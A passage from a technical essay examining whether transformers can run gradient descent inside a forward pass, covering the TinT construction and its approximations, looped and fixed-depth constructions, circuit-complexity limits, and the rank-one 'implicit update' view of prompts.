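with all three constants below 150. (The theorem as printed multiplies the first term by a further D². The paper's itemised count does not, and it is the itemised count that matches the reported sizes.) That count gives constants of 85, 91 and 63. For OPT-125M, with L = 12, D = 768, m = 12, S = 4 and T = 2,048, this comes to about 106 million parameters for each auxiliary layer and just under 1.3 billion in all, which the paper reports as 1.2 billion. It covers one forward pass, one backward pass and one update. A second set of forward modules for the final prediction would add about 0.4 billion, which still fits the paper's description of "less than 2 billion".

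The largest term in the simulator's parameter count grows with L·D², as does the size of the auxiliary model, so the ratio of simulator size to auxiliary size stays roughly constant. According to the paper, the simulator has 3.4 billion parameters for OPT-350M, 10.8 billion for OPT-1.3B and 21.8 billion for OPT-2.7B. A simulator that takes one step is therefore eight to ten times as large as the model it trains.

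### Three shortcuts in the gradient

TinT is this small only because it approximates the gradient. An exact version is possible, but Panigrahi and colleagues say it would be orders of magnitude larger.

The first shortcut concerns layer normalization, an operation that transformers apply to their vectors to keep the numbers in a steady range. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

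f(x) = (x − μ)/σ

Passing a gradient ∂y back through f requires products of several activations, and each product costs a feed-forward layer. TinT instead moves x a small distance ε in the direction of the gradient, normalizes again and looks at the difference:

∂x ≈ (f(x + ε∂y) − f(x)) / ε

The shortcut needs only additions and the normalization that transformers already contain. For x = (1, 2, 3) and ∂y = (1, 0, 0), the exact answer is (0.204, −0.408, 0.204), and the shortcut with ε = 0.01 gives (0.206, −0.410, 0.205). Backpropagation multiplies ∂y by the transpose of the derivative matrix, while the shortcut estimates the product with the matrix itself. For layer normalization the matrix is symmetric, so the two products are the same. TinT uses a similar shortcut for the nonlinear functions inside feed-forward layers, where each output depends on only one input, so the matrix is also symmetric.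 The matrices of linear layers are generally not symmetric, so TinT can't use the shortcut there and computes those gradients with attention, as in the table.

The second shortcut concerns attention. The input to an attention layer affects the output in three ways, through queries, keys and values, and the exact gradient has a term for each:

∂x = W_Qᵀ∂q + W_Kᵀ∂k + W_Vᵀ∂v

TinT keeps only the last term, which accounts for what each token contributes when others attend to it but treats the attention shares as fixed. Computing the other two terms would take at least two attention layers and a feed-forward layer. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that these two terms are small if every head gives nearly all its attention to a single token. If a head gives a share of 0.99 to one token, for example, small changes to the queries and keys hardly change its attention, so their gradients are close to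 zero. The proof does not cover heads that spread their attention over many tokens. For those heads, the evidence that dropping the terms is acceptable comes from experiments, including earlier work by Malladi and colleagues in which rough gradient estimates did not harm fine-tuning.

The third shortcut is to leave many weights unchanged. TinT updates the feed-forward matrices, but in the attention layers it updates only the value parameters. It doesn't update the scale parameters of layer normalization or the table of token vectors. This is probably the least worrying of the three shortcuts, because practitioners often get good results from fine-tuning only a small set of parameters, using methods such as LoRA.

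### Does the approximate gradient work?

Panigrahi and colleagues ran TinT on real text, which they say nobody had done with such a construction before. In the first experiment, they trained the auxiliary model on the first 30, 50, 70 or 90% of each sequence from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on the rest. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. They compared TinT with the unchanged auxiliary model and with ordinary fine-tuning of that model on the same text.

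| Auxiliary model | Method | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Unchanged | 25.6 | 24.9 | 24.5 | 23.3 |
| GPT-2 | TinT | 25.1 | 24.3 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-2 | Fine-tuning | 24.9 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 22.2 |
| OPT-125M | Unchanged | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| OPT-125M | TinT | 29.3 | 28.4 | 27.5 | 27.4 |
| OPT-125M | Fine-tuning | 29.0 | 28.2 | 27.4 | 27.4 |

TinT's gains are small, but so are those from real fine-tuning, because a model cannot learn much from a few steps on part of one passage. TinT achieves between half and all of the improvement that fine-tuning does. For GPT-2 at 30%, it lowers perplexity by 0.5, while fine-tuning lowers it by 0.7. This is good evidence that TinT's shortcuts preserve most of what matters in the gradient.

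The second experiment used seven classification tasks: five on whether a text is positive or negative, one on whether a sentence is subjective, and one on the topic of a news story. The model's answer was the label word, such as "positive" or "negative", to which it gave the highest probability. In the condition without examples, TinT trained the auxiliary model on the text to be classified, without its label. In the other condition, it trained the auxiliary model on 32 labelled examples. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125M directly and tested OPT-1.3B, an ordinary pre-trained model about the same size as TinT.

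They scored everything twice. The calibrated scores correct for a model's general preference for one label word, by dividing each word's probability by the probability it has after the bare prompt. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Model | No examples | 32 examples | No examples, calibrated | 32 examples, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 68.6 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 62.2 |
| TinT with OPT-125M | 72.0 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 74.3 |
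| OPT-125M, fine-tuned | 73.2 | 74.6 | 61.1 | 74.1 |
| OPT-1.3B | 57.5 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 80.2 |

TinT stays close to real fine-tuning in every column, which again supports the shortcuts. It leads by 1.8 points with 32 examples, but the fine-tuned score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across random draws of examples, so the lead is not evidence that approximate gradients are better than exact ones.

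The improvement over plain OPT-125M is harder to interpret. The abstract reports a gain of 4 to 16 points, but without calibration the average scores rise by 3.4 points with no examples and by 25.9 points with 32. The larger gain is due in large part to a low baseline. With 32 examples in its prompt, OPT-125M scored 50.5, only slightly above the 46 or so expected from random guessing, so it was barely using the examples, and it scored much higher without them.

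The detailed results suggest that most of the 25.9 points come from taking the examples out of the prompt. In some runs TinT trained on each example separately, and in others it joined all 32 into one long text. With the loss computed over all tokens and four updates to the top three layers, the runs with separate examples averaged 68.7, and every task was within a point of OPT-125M's score without examples. The runs with joined examples averaged 50.6 and matched OPT-125M's score with examples almost exactly. Apparently the updates had hardly any effect in these runs, and the scores depended on whether the examples were still in the prompt when the model answered.

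TinT does learn from the 32 examples, but the uncalibrated headline figure of 76.4 overstates how much. A fairer estimate is the rise from 68.6 to 73.2, the average for the best single configuration, which computed the loss on the label words only. No configuration reached 76.4, which seems to come from choosing the best configuration and learning rate separately for each task and each draw of examples. With calibration, the best configuration gained more, rising from 57.6 to 69.8.

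### The step to existing models

With 32 examples and no calibration, TinT scores 76.4 and OPT-1.3B scores 75.3. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest from this that the abilities of existing models "may be understood via the simulation of smaller auxiliary models". The similar scores are weak evidence for that, because OPT-1.3B's uncalibrated scores are a poor measure of its ability. Without examples it scores 57.5, well below the 68.6 of a model a tenth its size. The larger model is unlikely to understand these texts less well, so the prompts or label words probably suited it badly. Calibration raises its score with 32 examples to 80.2 and lowers TinT's to 74.3.

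Even where the uncalibrated averages are similar, the scores on individual tasks differ widely. With 32 examples, OPT-1.3B gets 89.8% on SST-2, a set of film reviews, while TinT gets 73.7%. On the subjectivity task, TinT gets 82.3% and OPT-1.3B gets 74.2%. Even if the scores had matched on every task, they would be evidence only about how the two systems behave.

The most basic difference between TinT and a model like OPT-1.3B is that TinT's weights were constructed rather than learned, which leaves open whether training would ever produce such weights. The small transformers trained on regression problems needed only a few attention layers to approximate gradient descent on a linear model. TinT needs hundreds of coordinated modules, and a partly assembled version might not improve prediction at all, in which case training would be unlikely to produce the rest.

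TinT also receives a working language model as part of its input. An ordinary model receives only text, but it could store the starting weights θ among its own weights and copy them into its activations, because θ is the same for every prompt. Pretraining would then have to produce both a complete small language model inside the large one, stored in a form the rest of the network can use, and the machinery for fine-tuning it.

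Unlike GPT-2, OPT and most other large language models, TinT also lets positions in its training text attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The paper explains that the loss at each token depends on the next token. The simulator could handle that by computing the loss one position later, but backpropagation also carries gradients from later tokens to earlier ones, and the update requires the prefix, at the start of the sequence, to attend to the text that follows it. In GPT-2, later text cannot change the activations at the first positions, so updated weights could never be stored there. A model with attention like GPT-2's would have to assemble them at positions after the training text, and TinT's parameter count does not cover such a design. This difference is a weaker objection for existing models that read their prompt in both directions.

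Some of TinT's parts are also unusual, and Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge "structural modifications" to the standard transformer. In the construction, the module that computes the loss applies softmax inside a feed-forward layer, and in their code a dedicated component does part of that computation. Backpropagation through attention also depends on how strongly later tokens attended to each earlier one. The simulator must either transpose its table of attention shares, which ordinary layers can't do, or store the shares at every position. With 12 heads and 2,048 tokens, each position would have to store 24,576 numbers, eight times the width of TinT's vectors.

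Finally, TinT takes very few steps. The main text limits it to three, although the appendix reports runs with four. Every step adds depth, so the researchers fixed the total amount of updating, which allowed either one update to all 12 layers or several updates to the top few. A later construction by Wu, Su and colleagues, in *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, also gets deeper with every step. It needs (2N + 4)L layers for L gradient steps on an auxiliary network of N layers, or 28 layers for a single step on a 12-layer network. The experiments show that a few steps can adjust a model that is already competent, but they could not train one from scratch.

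None of this makes internal fine-tuning impossible in existing models, and TinT removes one argument against it. Before this paper, one could dismiss the idea for any auxiliary model of useful size because the simulator would need trillions of parameters, which the paper says is why the safety concern had "felt minor". Size alone no longer rules the idea out, since many language models have far more than two billion parameters.

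TinT's size is still a reason to doubt that smaller models learn to work this way. A TinT with 1.2 billion parameters uses all of them to run and train a model a tenth as large, and its predictions are only as good as that model's. OPT-1.3B uses its weights to predict text directly, and it does better when given calibration and 32 examples. Because pretraining optimises for prediction, it is unlikely to favour TinT's arrangement at this scale. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the same machinery would take up a small fraction of the weights, so this argument is much weaker.

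Panigrahi and colleagues go further beyond their construction in some parts of the paper than in others. They kept the abstract's remark about intricate subroutines when the paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2024, and they write in the impact statement that existing models can "plausibly" fine-tune a complex model internally. They are most cautious in the discussion section, where they admit that their insight is limited and add that they have not yet examined what biases one-step gradient descent might introduce into the auxiliary model. The experiments support the cautious version. They measure how well TinT's approximate gradient trains GPT-2 and OPT-125M. The only ordinary model of TinT's size included is OPT-1.3B, and the researchers report its accuracy scores but do not examine its activations.

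## What other procedures fit inside a transformer, and what does fixed depth rule out?

Researchers have also hand-set the weights of transformers to run arbitrary programs, train other kinds of neural network, or carry out an algorithm given in the prompt. In all these procedures, some steps depend on earlier ones, and the number of layers limits how many such steps a forward pass can perform. The constructions differ mainly in how they provide the extra steps.

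### A computer with one instruction

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer that executes a single instruction called SUBLEQ. SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number in memory cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it continues with the next instruction. Given unlimited memory, this one instruction is enough to write any program.

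For example, three instructions can multiply 4 by 3. The memory holds x = −4, total = 0, count = 3, one = 1 and zero = 0.

1. SUBLEQ(x, total, 2) subtracts −4 from the total, which adds 4.
2. SUBLEQ(one, count, 4) lowers the count by 1 and jumps to the end of the program when it reaches 0.
3. SUBLEQ(zero, zero, 1) always jumps back to instruction 1, because 0 − 0 is 0.

The total goes from 0 to 4, 8 and 12, and the program stops after executing eight instructions.

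The transformer's input sequence contains the program, the memory and a scratchpad. Each position's address is its number in binary, written with +1 and −1. With eight positions, an address has three entries, so its dot product with itself is 3 and its dot product with any other address is at most 1. If the network scales these products up before the softmax, nearly all the attention goes to the matching position, which lets the network fetch the contents of that position. The network uses nine layers to execute an instruction. It copies the instruction to the scratchpad, fetches the two numbers, subtracts, writes the result back and works out which instruction comes next.

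The output of the ninth layer then goes back into the first layer, and the same nine layers execute the next instruction. Standard language models have no such loop, so they would need 72 layers to run the eight instructions above this way. Multiplying by 30 instead of 3 would take 89 instructions and 801 layers.

Giannou and colleagues also replace the subtraction with more powerful operations, such as matrix multiplication. A 13-layer looped transformer can then train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent with backpropagation. Each pass through the loop uses all 13 layers, and a gradient step is a program that takes several passes. Giannou and colleagues call it "conceivable" that models like GPT-3 use similar internal subroutines, but warn that their designs have nothing in common with how real language models are trained. *Loom* (2026) extends the idea to 22 types of instruction,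 which all share one subtraction circuit. It runs a 210-instruction game of Snake and a 284-instruction Sudoku solver, using the same eight layers for every step.

### Training a deep network without a loop

Wu and colleagues use no loop, so their simulator gets deeper with every gradient step. The auxiliary model is a feed-forward network with N layers. Each position in the prompt contains one example and a complete copy of the auxiliary weights. A gradient step has five parts:

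| Part of the step | Layers |
|---|---|
| Compute the output of each auxiliary layer | N |
| Compute the slopes of the activation functions | 1 |
| Compute how the loss changes with the prediction | 1 |
| Carry the error back through the auxiliary layers | N |
| Update the weights and keep them within fixed bounds | 2 |

This adds up to 2N + 4 layers per step, or (2N + 4)L layers for L steps. The N layers that carry the error back are not standard transformer layers, because they multiply activations entry by entry.

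The copies of the weights make the simulator very wide. An auxiliary model with as many weights as GPT-2 would require vectors of more than 100 million numbers at every position, while TinT needs 3,072. The formal statement of the problem also sets all the auxiliary weights to zero at the start. The gradient of a deep ReLU network without bias terms is zero there too, so gradient descent would never change them. A useful version would have to start with other weights, as TinT does.

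Wu and colleagues also trained transformers on data generated by networks with three, four and six layers. The transformers predicted as well as networks trained directly on the examples. However, the networks used for testing had the same depth and width as those used in training, and Wu and colleagues note that the trained transformers do not always achieve the theoretical construction. The match in performance is therefore stronger evidence for the as-if claim than for the claim that training finds this algorithm.

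### Algorithms supplied in the prompt

In the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues and of Panigrahi and colleagues, the simulator's weights fix the learning algorithm. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) specifies the algorithm in the prompt instead. The paper first proves that one layer of softmax attention can compute functions of the form f(w·x − y) as precisely as desired. Many learning algorithms use such functions. In gradient descent on a linear model, for example, w·x − y is the prediction error.

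Another construction uses two attention layers with fixed weights. The prompt contains an algorithm's numerical parameters, encoded so that the correct positions match much more strongly than the others, which forces softmax to follow the intended computation. Changing these parameters makes the same two layers run a different algorithm, such as ridge regression instead of gradient descent. Each algorithm must be simple enough for a single attention layer to implement. According to *DeepThink* (2026), the designer must also fix the class of functions, the accuracy and the maximum number of combined operations before choosing the weights.

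The prompt in these proofs is a set of specially designed vectors. A request in English to "use ridge regression" would work only if earlier layers translated it into such vectors, and the proofs don't cover that translation. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses a similar kind of prompt to specify the weights of a whole neural network, which a fixed transformer then emulates. The transformer generates tokens during the emulation, so it uses more than one forward pass.

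### Percepta's interpreter

The AI company Percepta has built a transformer that runs ordinary computer programs. Its weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C programs can be translated into (Tzamos, 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*). The network has seven layers and uses vectors of only 36 numbers. According to the summary in Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026), it can run C programs for millions of steps.

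Those steps are spread over many forward passes. To add 3 and 5, the model receives a four-line program and writes out its execution. It puts 3 into memory, then 5, then their sum 8, and finally writes the output and a token to halt. Each instruction takes up to five tokens, and every token requires its own forward pass, so the intermediate results are readable in the text. A single forward pass only looks up a few earlier results and chooses the next token.

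The model cannot erase what it has written, so it finds the contents of memory cell i by searching the text for the latest entry. Suppose an entry for cell j has the key (2j, −j²) and the query for cell i is (i, 1). Their product is

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is largest when j = i. Because each key has only two numbers, the keys are points in a plane, and the best match always lies on the outer boundary of these points. Searching that boundary takes time proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, whereas ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier position. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and a solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes. Three minutes at 30,000 tokens per second is 5.4 million forward passes.

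It is unclear whether Percepta compiled the weights or trained them. The article mentions "compilation machinery" for generating them, but also says the model learns its interpreter. The system is therefore poor evidence about which procedures training produces.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what transformers with a fixed number of layers can do, whatever their weights. If the precision of such a transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and checks the count against a threshold. The circuit may have more gates for longer inputs, but the longest chain of gates from input to output must stay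 below a fixed length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the limit to precision far beyond anything practical.

Many problems that look easy probably lie outside TC⁰, such as tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, checking whether a path connects two points in a network, and working out what follows from a list of if–then rules. The argument for this relies on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

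The limit applies to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, computed in a single forward pass without rereading tokens that the model has written. A particular model may still solve every instance it is ever given, or give mostly correct answers to longer ones.

These results do not rule out TinT. Three gradient steps on a 12-layer network take the same number of sequential operations whether the prompt has ten examples or a thousand, because a layer can add up the contributions of all the examples at once. Updating the weights after every example is harder, since a thousand examples require a thousand updates, each starting from the result of the last. A fixed-depth network could do this for arbitrarily long prompts only if it could compute the final weights without making the updates one at a time.

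### Shortcuts by doubling

Some tasks have a partial shortcut that makes the number of dependent steps grow much more slowly than the input. For example, to track 1,024 rearrangements, one can combine neighbouring pairs to get 512, combine those to get 256, and so on. Each round combines all its pairs in parallel, so ten rounds are enough.

The same trick works for gradient descent on a linear model. In the earlier example with the rule "multiply by three", each step changes w to 0.5w + 1.5. Two steps change it to 0.25w + 2.25, and four to 0.0625w + 2.8125. By repeatedly combining the update with itself, a network could do the work of 1,024 steps in ten rounds. A transformer can therefore make more steps' worth of progress on a linear model than it has layers. In a deep auxiliary network, the gradient depends on the weights in a more complicated way, so the trick no longer works.

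Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that doubling works inside a transformer that repeats a block of layers about log₂ n times for an input of length n. Such a model can solve the path problem and recognise any regular language, so it can do any task that requires tracking which of a fixed number of states a system is in, such as the current arrangement of five objects.

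For the path problem, the transformer first marks which points have a direct connection. It then finds all paths of up to two connections, then four, then eight, by checking whether some intermediate point joins two shorter paths. Each doubling takes two layers, and 18 more prepare the input and read out the answer. By this count, a 32-layer model can handle a network of 128 points, and an 80-layer model can handle more than two billion. But for n points, the construction also needs n³ extra token positions to check all the intermediate points, which is about 2.1 million positions for 128 points and around 10²⁸ for two billion. The number of positions therefore limits the size of the network long before the number of layers does.

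For tracking a fixed number of states, one version of the construction uses 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. This allows sequences of up to 64 items with 32 layers and 262,144 with 80. (The paper's own figures of 107 and 440,000 ignore the rounding.)

Training can apparently find solutions of this kind. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects and measured the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95% accurate. According to their fitted line, every 4.8 additional layers doubled this length. Doubling the width of the vectors added only about seven rearrangements.

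### Filler tokens and written steps

A longer prompt gives the network more positions to compute with. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, studied inputs padded with blank tokens, up to a number that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. They showed that an idealised fixed-depth transformer can then solve every problem in TC⁰ and nothing outside it. The extra positions allow the network to check many possibilities at once, for example by giving each combination of values its own position. But all positions pass through the layers in parallel, so padding doesn't increase the number of sequential steps. The limit rises if the network can also repeat its layers. The survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes this recurrence as adding sequential depth, whereas padding adds workspace.

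Filler tokens could also remove an obstacle to running TinT in models like GPT-2, whose positions cannot attend to later text. Merrill and Sabharwal show that such a model can simulate one that attends in both directions if it has a new set of positions for every layer. Each set attends to the set before it, which already covers the whole text. The proof uses idealised attention that uses only the best matches. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a 100-layer network processing 2,048 tokens would need 204,800 extra positions.

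A token that the model writes does add sequential steps, because the choice of token depends on the last layer and the token then enters the first layer of the next forward pass. An 80-layer model that writes 100 tokens can run up to 8,000 layers in sequence. To track the five objects, it can write down their arrangement after every change, so that each forward pass has to handle only one change.

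A model that writes out intermediate steps remains limited to TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, as Merrill and Sabharwal explain in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. This is because so few tokens can form only a limited number of different texts, which a wide network could check in parallel. For example, ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1 have 1,024 combinations.

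Only the token the model writes returns to the first layer. Later positions can attend to earlier activations, but a result from layer 60 becomes available to them only at layer 61. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, so a model that updated an auxiliary network in its upper layers could not send the new weights back to its lower layers for more training unless it wrote them out over many tokens. Without written steps, the number of layers limits internal fine-tuning, however long the answer is.

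### Counting layers

Wu and colleagues' formula gives 3 × 28 = 84 transformer layers for simulating three gradient steps on a 12-layer network. Running the network with its updated weights on a new input takes another 12 layers, for a total of 96.

Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers in its 70-billion-parameter version and 32 in a smaller one. Two steps and a prediction take 68 layers, which fit in the larger model, but even one step and a prediction take 40, too many for the smaller one. Both models would also need layers to understand the prompt and turn its words into suitable examples. A 12-layer feed-forward network is also simpler than a 12-layer transformer like GPT-2. GPT-2's feed-forward parts contain 24 matrices in sequence, and with N = 24 the formula gives 156 layers for three steps, not counting attention.

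These numbers show how many layers are enough for one particular construction. They do not show how many are necessary, and other constructions need far fewer:

| Construction | Model it trains | Layers per step | Layers for three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, main version | 12-layer network | 28 | 84 |
| Wu and colleagues, softmax version | 12-layer network | 4 | 12 |
| Von Oswald and colleagues | linear model | 1 | 3 |

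The softmax version needs only four layers per step, regardless of the auxiliary network's depth. Its proof relies on softmax transformers being able to approximate any suitable function. Such proofs usually save depth by making the network much wider, so the low layer count doesn't mean a network of practical size could do it.

Shallow auxiliary models also take fewer transformer layers to train. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) uses two transformer layers per training step for a two-layer network, where Wu and colleagues' formula gives eight. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* uses one layer per step for logistic regression, a simple classification method. Training a single attention layer to imitate one step, then repeating that layer, produced the same model as the paper's construction.

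Approximations can save layers even in the main version of Wu and colleagues' design. Suppose the simulator updates only the top three layers of the 12-layer network, as TinT did in some of its runs. The first step still needs 12 layers to compute the outputs, but only three to carry the error back. With the usual four, that makes 19. Because the lower nine layers aren't updated, their outputs stay the same, and each later step takes 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 layers. Three steps and a final prediction would take 42 layers instead of 96, and 42 is about half the depth of the larger Llama model.

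## Does every prompt act like a change to the weights?

Networks that carry out gradient descent in their activations need more layers for each additional step. *Learning without training*, by Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google Research, avoids this requirement by describing only what a prompt's effect is equivalent to. It proves that, for a given query, adding a prompt changes a transformer block's output exactly as a small change to the weights of its feed-forward layer would. The proof works for ordinary softmax attention and any prompt text, so the equivalence holds very broadly, but whether it also shows that models learn from their prompts is a separate question.

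### The rank-one formula

Take one block, in which attention comes first and the feed-forward layer second, and consider the position of the query x. Let a be the vector that attention produces there when x is the whole input, and a_C the vector it produces when the context C comes first. The feed-forward layer starts by multiplying this vector by a matrix W, and everything it does afterwards depends only on the product. A changed matrix W + ΔW will therefore give the same output without the context if

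(W + ΔW)·a = W·a_C

This means that ΔW·a must equal W(a_C − a). One matrix with this property is

ΔW = W(a_C − a)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

We can check the formula by multiplying it by a. Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², the denominator cancels, leaving W(a_C − a). The formula works whenever a is not zero.

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, so every row of ΔW is a multiple of aᵀ, and ΔW has rank one unless it is zero. A rank-one change can alter all million entries of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, but 2,000 numbers are enough to specify it.

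For example, let W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], and suppose attention produces a = (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. W maps the difference, (0, 1), to itself, and ‖a‖² = 1, so ΔW = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. With the context, the original matrix gives W·(1, 1) = (2, 1). Without it, the changed matrix gives [[2, 0], [1, 1]]·(1, 0) = (2, 1), so the rest of the layer receives the same numbers.

Real blocks also add the attention output to the feed-forward layer's output, so part of the context's effect bypasses W. The theorem accounts for this part by adding a_C − a to the layer's final bias, a constant vector added to its output. With the changes to both W and the bias, the block's output is the same as before, so the next block receives the same input and the argument can be repeated there. The 2026 revision of the paper applies this argument to a whole stack of blocks. Innocenti and Achour (2025),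 in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, independently extended the original result to every position in the text and to later blocks.

### Checking the identity

Dherin and colleagues trained a 10-layer transformer on linear regression with two-dimensional inputs. They gave it a full prompt, then changed its weights according to the formula and gave it the query alone. The two outputs differed by about a millionth, roughly what rounding errors would produce.

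Most current language models have no bias in their feed-forward layers, and many have two input matrices instead of one. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) worked out the weight changes for such designs. In Google's Gemma models, both input matrices get a rank-one change, and a vector that rescales the layer's output takes the place of the bias. They derived similar changes for Llama and Falcon, and for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward layers.

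In their main test, they asked Gemma 3 1B for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, changed the weights, and had the model write the forecast again. With 32-bit numbers, every token matched the original. With the less precise 16-bit numbers that are common in practice, 87.5% matched, because the formula divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%. The method also worked for Falcon-7B and for a prompt containing an image. But each set of weight changes is valid for only one token, so they had to recompute the changes for every new token, using both the prompt and the text written so far.

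### An update that the model never computes

These tests confirm the algebra and show that numerical errors are manageable, but they would have given the same results for a model that learned nothing from its prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues also prompted the model for exactly 20 words on the meaning of life without the letter e. The original model's response did not follow the constraint, and the model with changed weights reproduced that response.

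The identity also holds for a string of random characters and for a network with untrained weights. The matrix W in the example above was never trained. Innocenti and Achour show that you can replace a and a_C with any two vectors, as long as the first is not zero, and still get a rank-one matrix that makes up for the difference, so the second vector doesn't have to come from reading examples. The formula doesn't require attention either, and Dherin and colleagues note that it also holds for recurrent networks.

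They call the update "implicit" because the model never computes it. One of its two ingredients, the vector a, is what attention would have produced without the context. A model reading the context does not use a, because it multiplies a_C by W directly. Goldwaser and colleagues can calculate the changes only after running the model with the full prompt and recording its activations. The changes therefore summarise an effect the prompt has already had and cannot explain how attention arrived at a_C.

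There is also no unique update. In the example, [[0, 0], [1, 1]] would have worked as well as [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. Dherin and colleagues' formula picks the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries, which is a reasonable convention but not evidence about the network. The update's location is a choice too. Goldwaser and colleagues could in theory have put the prompt's whole effect into the last layer, but this caused numerical problems in practice, so they spread it over all the layers.

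The difference between the theorem's description and the model's mechanism is especially clear in GPT-J, an older open model. In each of its blocks, attention and the feed-forward layer process the same input in parallel, so the feed-forward layer never receives the output of that block's attention. The theorem still expresses that attention's effect as a change to the feed-forward weights.

The theorem depends on whether the feed-forward weights are flexible enough to produce any required output. Goldwaser and colleagues prove that it can fail if the layer ends with a normalisation step whose scale is fixed, because this limits the length of the layer's output, and no choice of weights can then make up for a large enough effect of attention. They know of no real model with this design. In their conclusion, they describe the theory as an account of how language models "implicitly fine-tune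 themselves on their context", but in their section on limitations they caution that the equivalence "does not imply that the transformer explicitly executes this exact learning algorithm".

### Why the gradient-descent form adds little

Dherin and colleagues also write the implicit update as a series of gradient steps. Suppose the context arrives one token at a time, and let Wᵢ be the changed matrix after i tokens. The step from Wᵢ to Wᵢ₊₁ is then a gradient step with step size 1/‖a‖² on the loss

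Lᵢ(W) = trace(Δᵢᵀ W)

Here Δᵢ = ‖a‖²(Wᵢ − Wᵢ₊₁), and the trace is the sum of each entry of Δᵢ times the matching entry of W. The gradient of this loss is Δᵢ, so a gradient step of size 1/‖a‖² takes Wᵢ to Wᵢ₊₁ by definition.

In the example, suppose the first token of the context moves the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 0.8), and the second moves it to (1, 1). The lower-left entry of the matrix, w, goes from 0 to 0.8 and then to 1. The loss for the first step is −0.8w, and the loss for the second is −0.2w. If the second token had been misleading and moved w back to 0.3, the loss for that step would have been 0.5w, and the step would still have counted as gradient descent.

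One can describe any sequence of matrices as gradient steps in this way, even a random one. The losses used in the description are different at every step, have no minimum, and can be written down only once the update is known. An ordinary loss, such as the squared error on the examples, exists before the update and determines it. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge in the revised paper that the gradient form follows algebraically from adding the updates.

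They also found that the steps get smaller as the model reads more examples, which they take as a sign of convergence. But attention computes a weighted average, and a new item changes an average less when many items are already in it. The steps would also shrink in an untrained network that spread its attention evenly over the prompt.

### What would make it evidence of learning

De Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning counts as learning in the mathematical sense, but that fully characterising it requires empirical work. The implicit update also needs empirical study, because it is evidence for a learning procedure only if it has properties that the algebra does not guarantee.

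One such property is that the implicit update follows a loss stated in advance. For example, a model given the prompt `1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →` might act, after the first example, as if the multiplier were 1.5, and so predict 3 for the input 2. Under gradient descent on the squared error, the example `2 → 6` should then raise the multiplier, `2 → 3` should leave it unchanged, and `2 → 1` should lower it, with the size of each change proportional to the error. A researcher could calculate the implicit update for each of these prompts and check whether it behaves this way, since many updates that satisfy the identity would not.

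A learned change should also be useful for more than one query. Fine-tuning on `1 → 3` and `2 → 6` produces a single set of weights that is then used for 4, 5 and any other input. The implicit update is not guaranteed to carry over in this way. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a second query gives (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The correct result is again (2, 1), but the matrix changed for the first query gives (0, 1), the same as the original matrix. Dherin and colleagues prove that their update never affects vectors at right angles to the one it was calculated for.

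Even an update with both properties would show only that the model behaves as if it ran the procedure, not that it does.

Dherin and colleagues provide limited evidence that the implicit update resembles real fine-tuning. They used a one-layer transformer trained on regression with two-dimensional inputs and gave it a task it had not seen. They fine-tuned W by gradient descent, one example at a time, with a step size tuned for the task. Separately, they calculated the implicit update for the same examples. As the number of examples grew, the error on a test query fell similarly in both conditions.

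The theorem implies, however, that the error under the implicit update is the error of the model with the examples in its prompt. The experiment therefore shows that prompting and fine-tuning both do better with more examples, as any competent method would. When inputs are two-dimensional and there is no noise, two examples normally determine the answer, so methods have little room to differ. A more informative test would have compared the implicit update itself with the change in W produced by fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues, among others, have compared prompting with fine-tuning in real language models and found discrepancies.

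### One patch for a whole prompt

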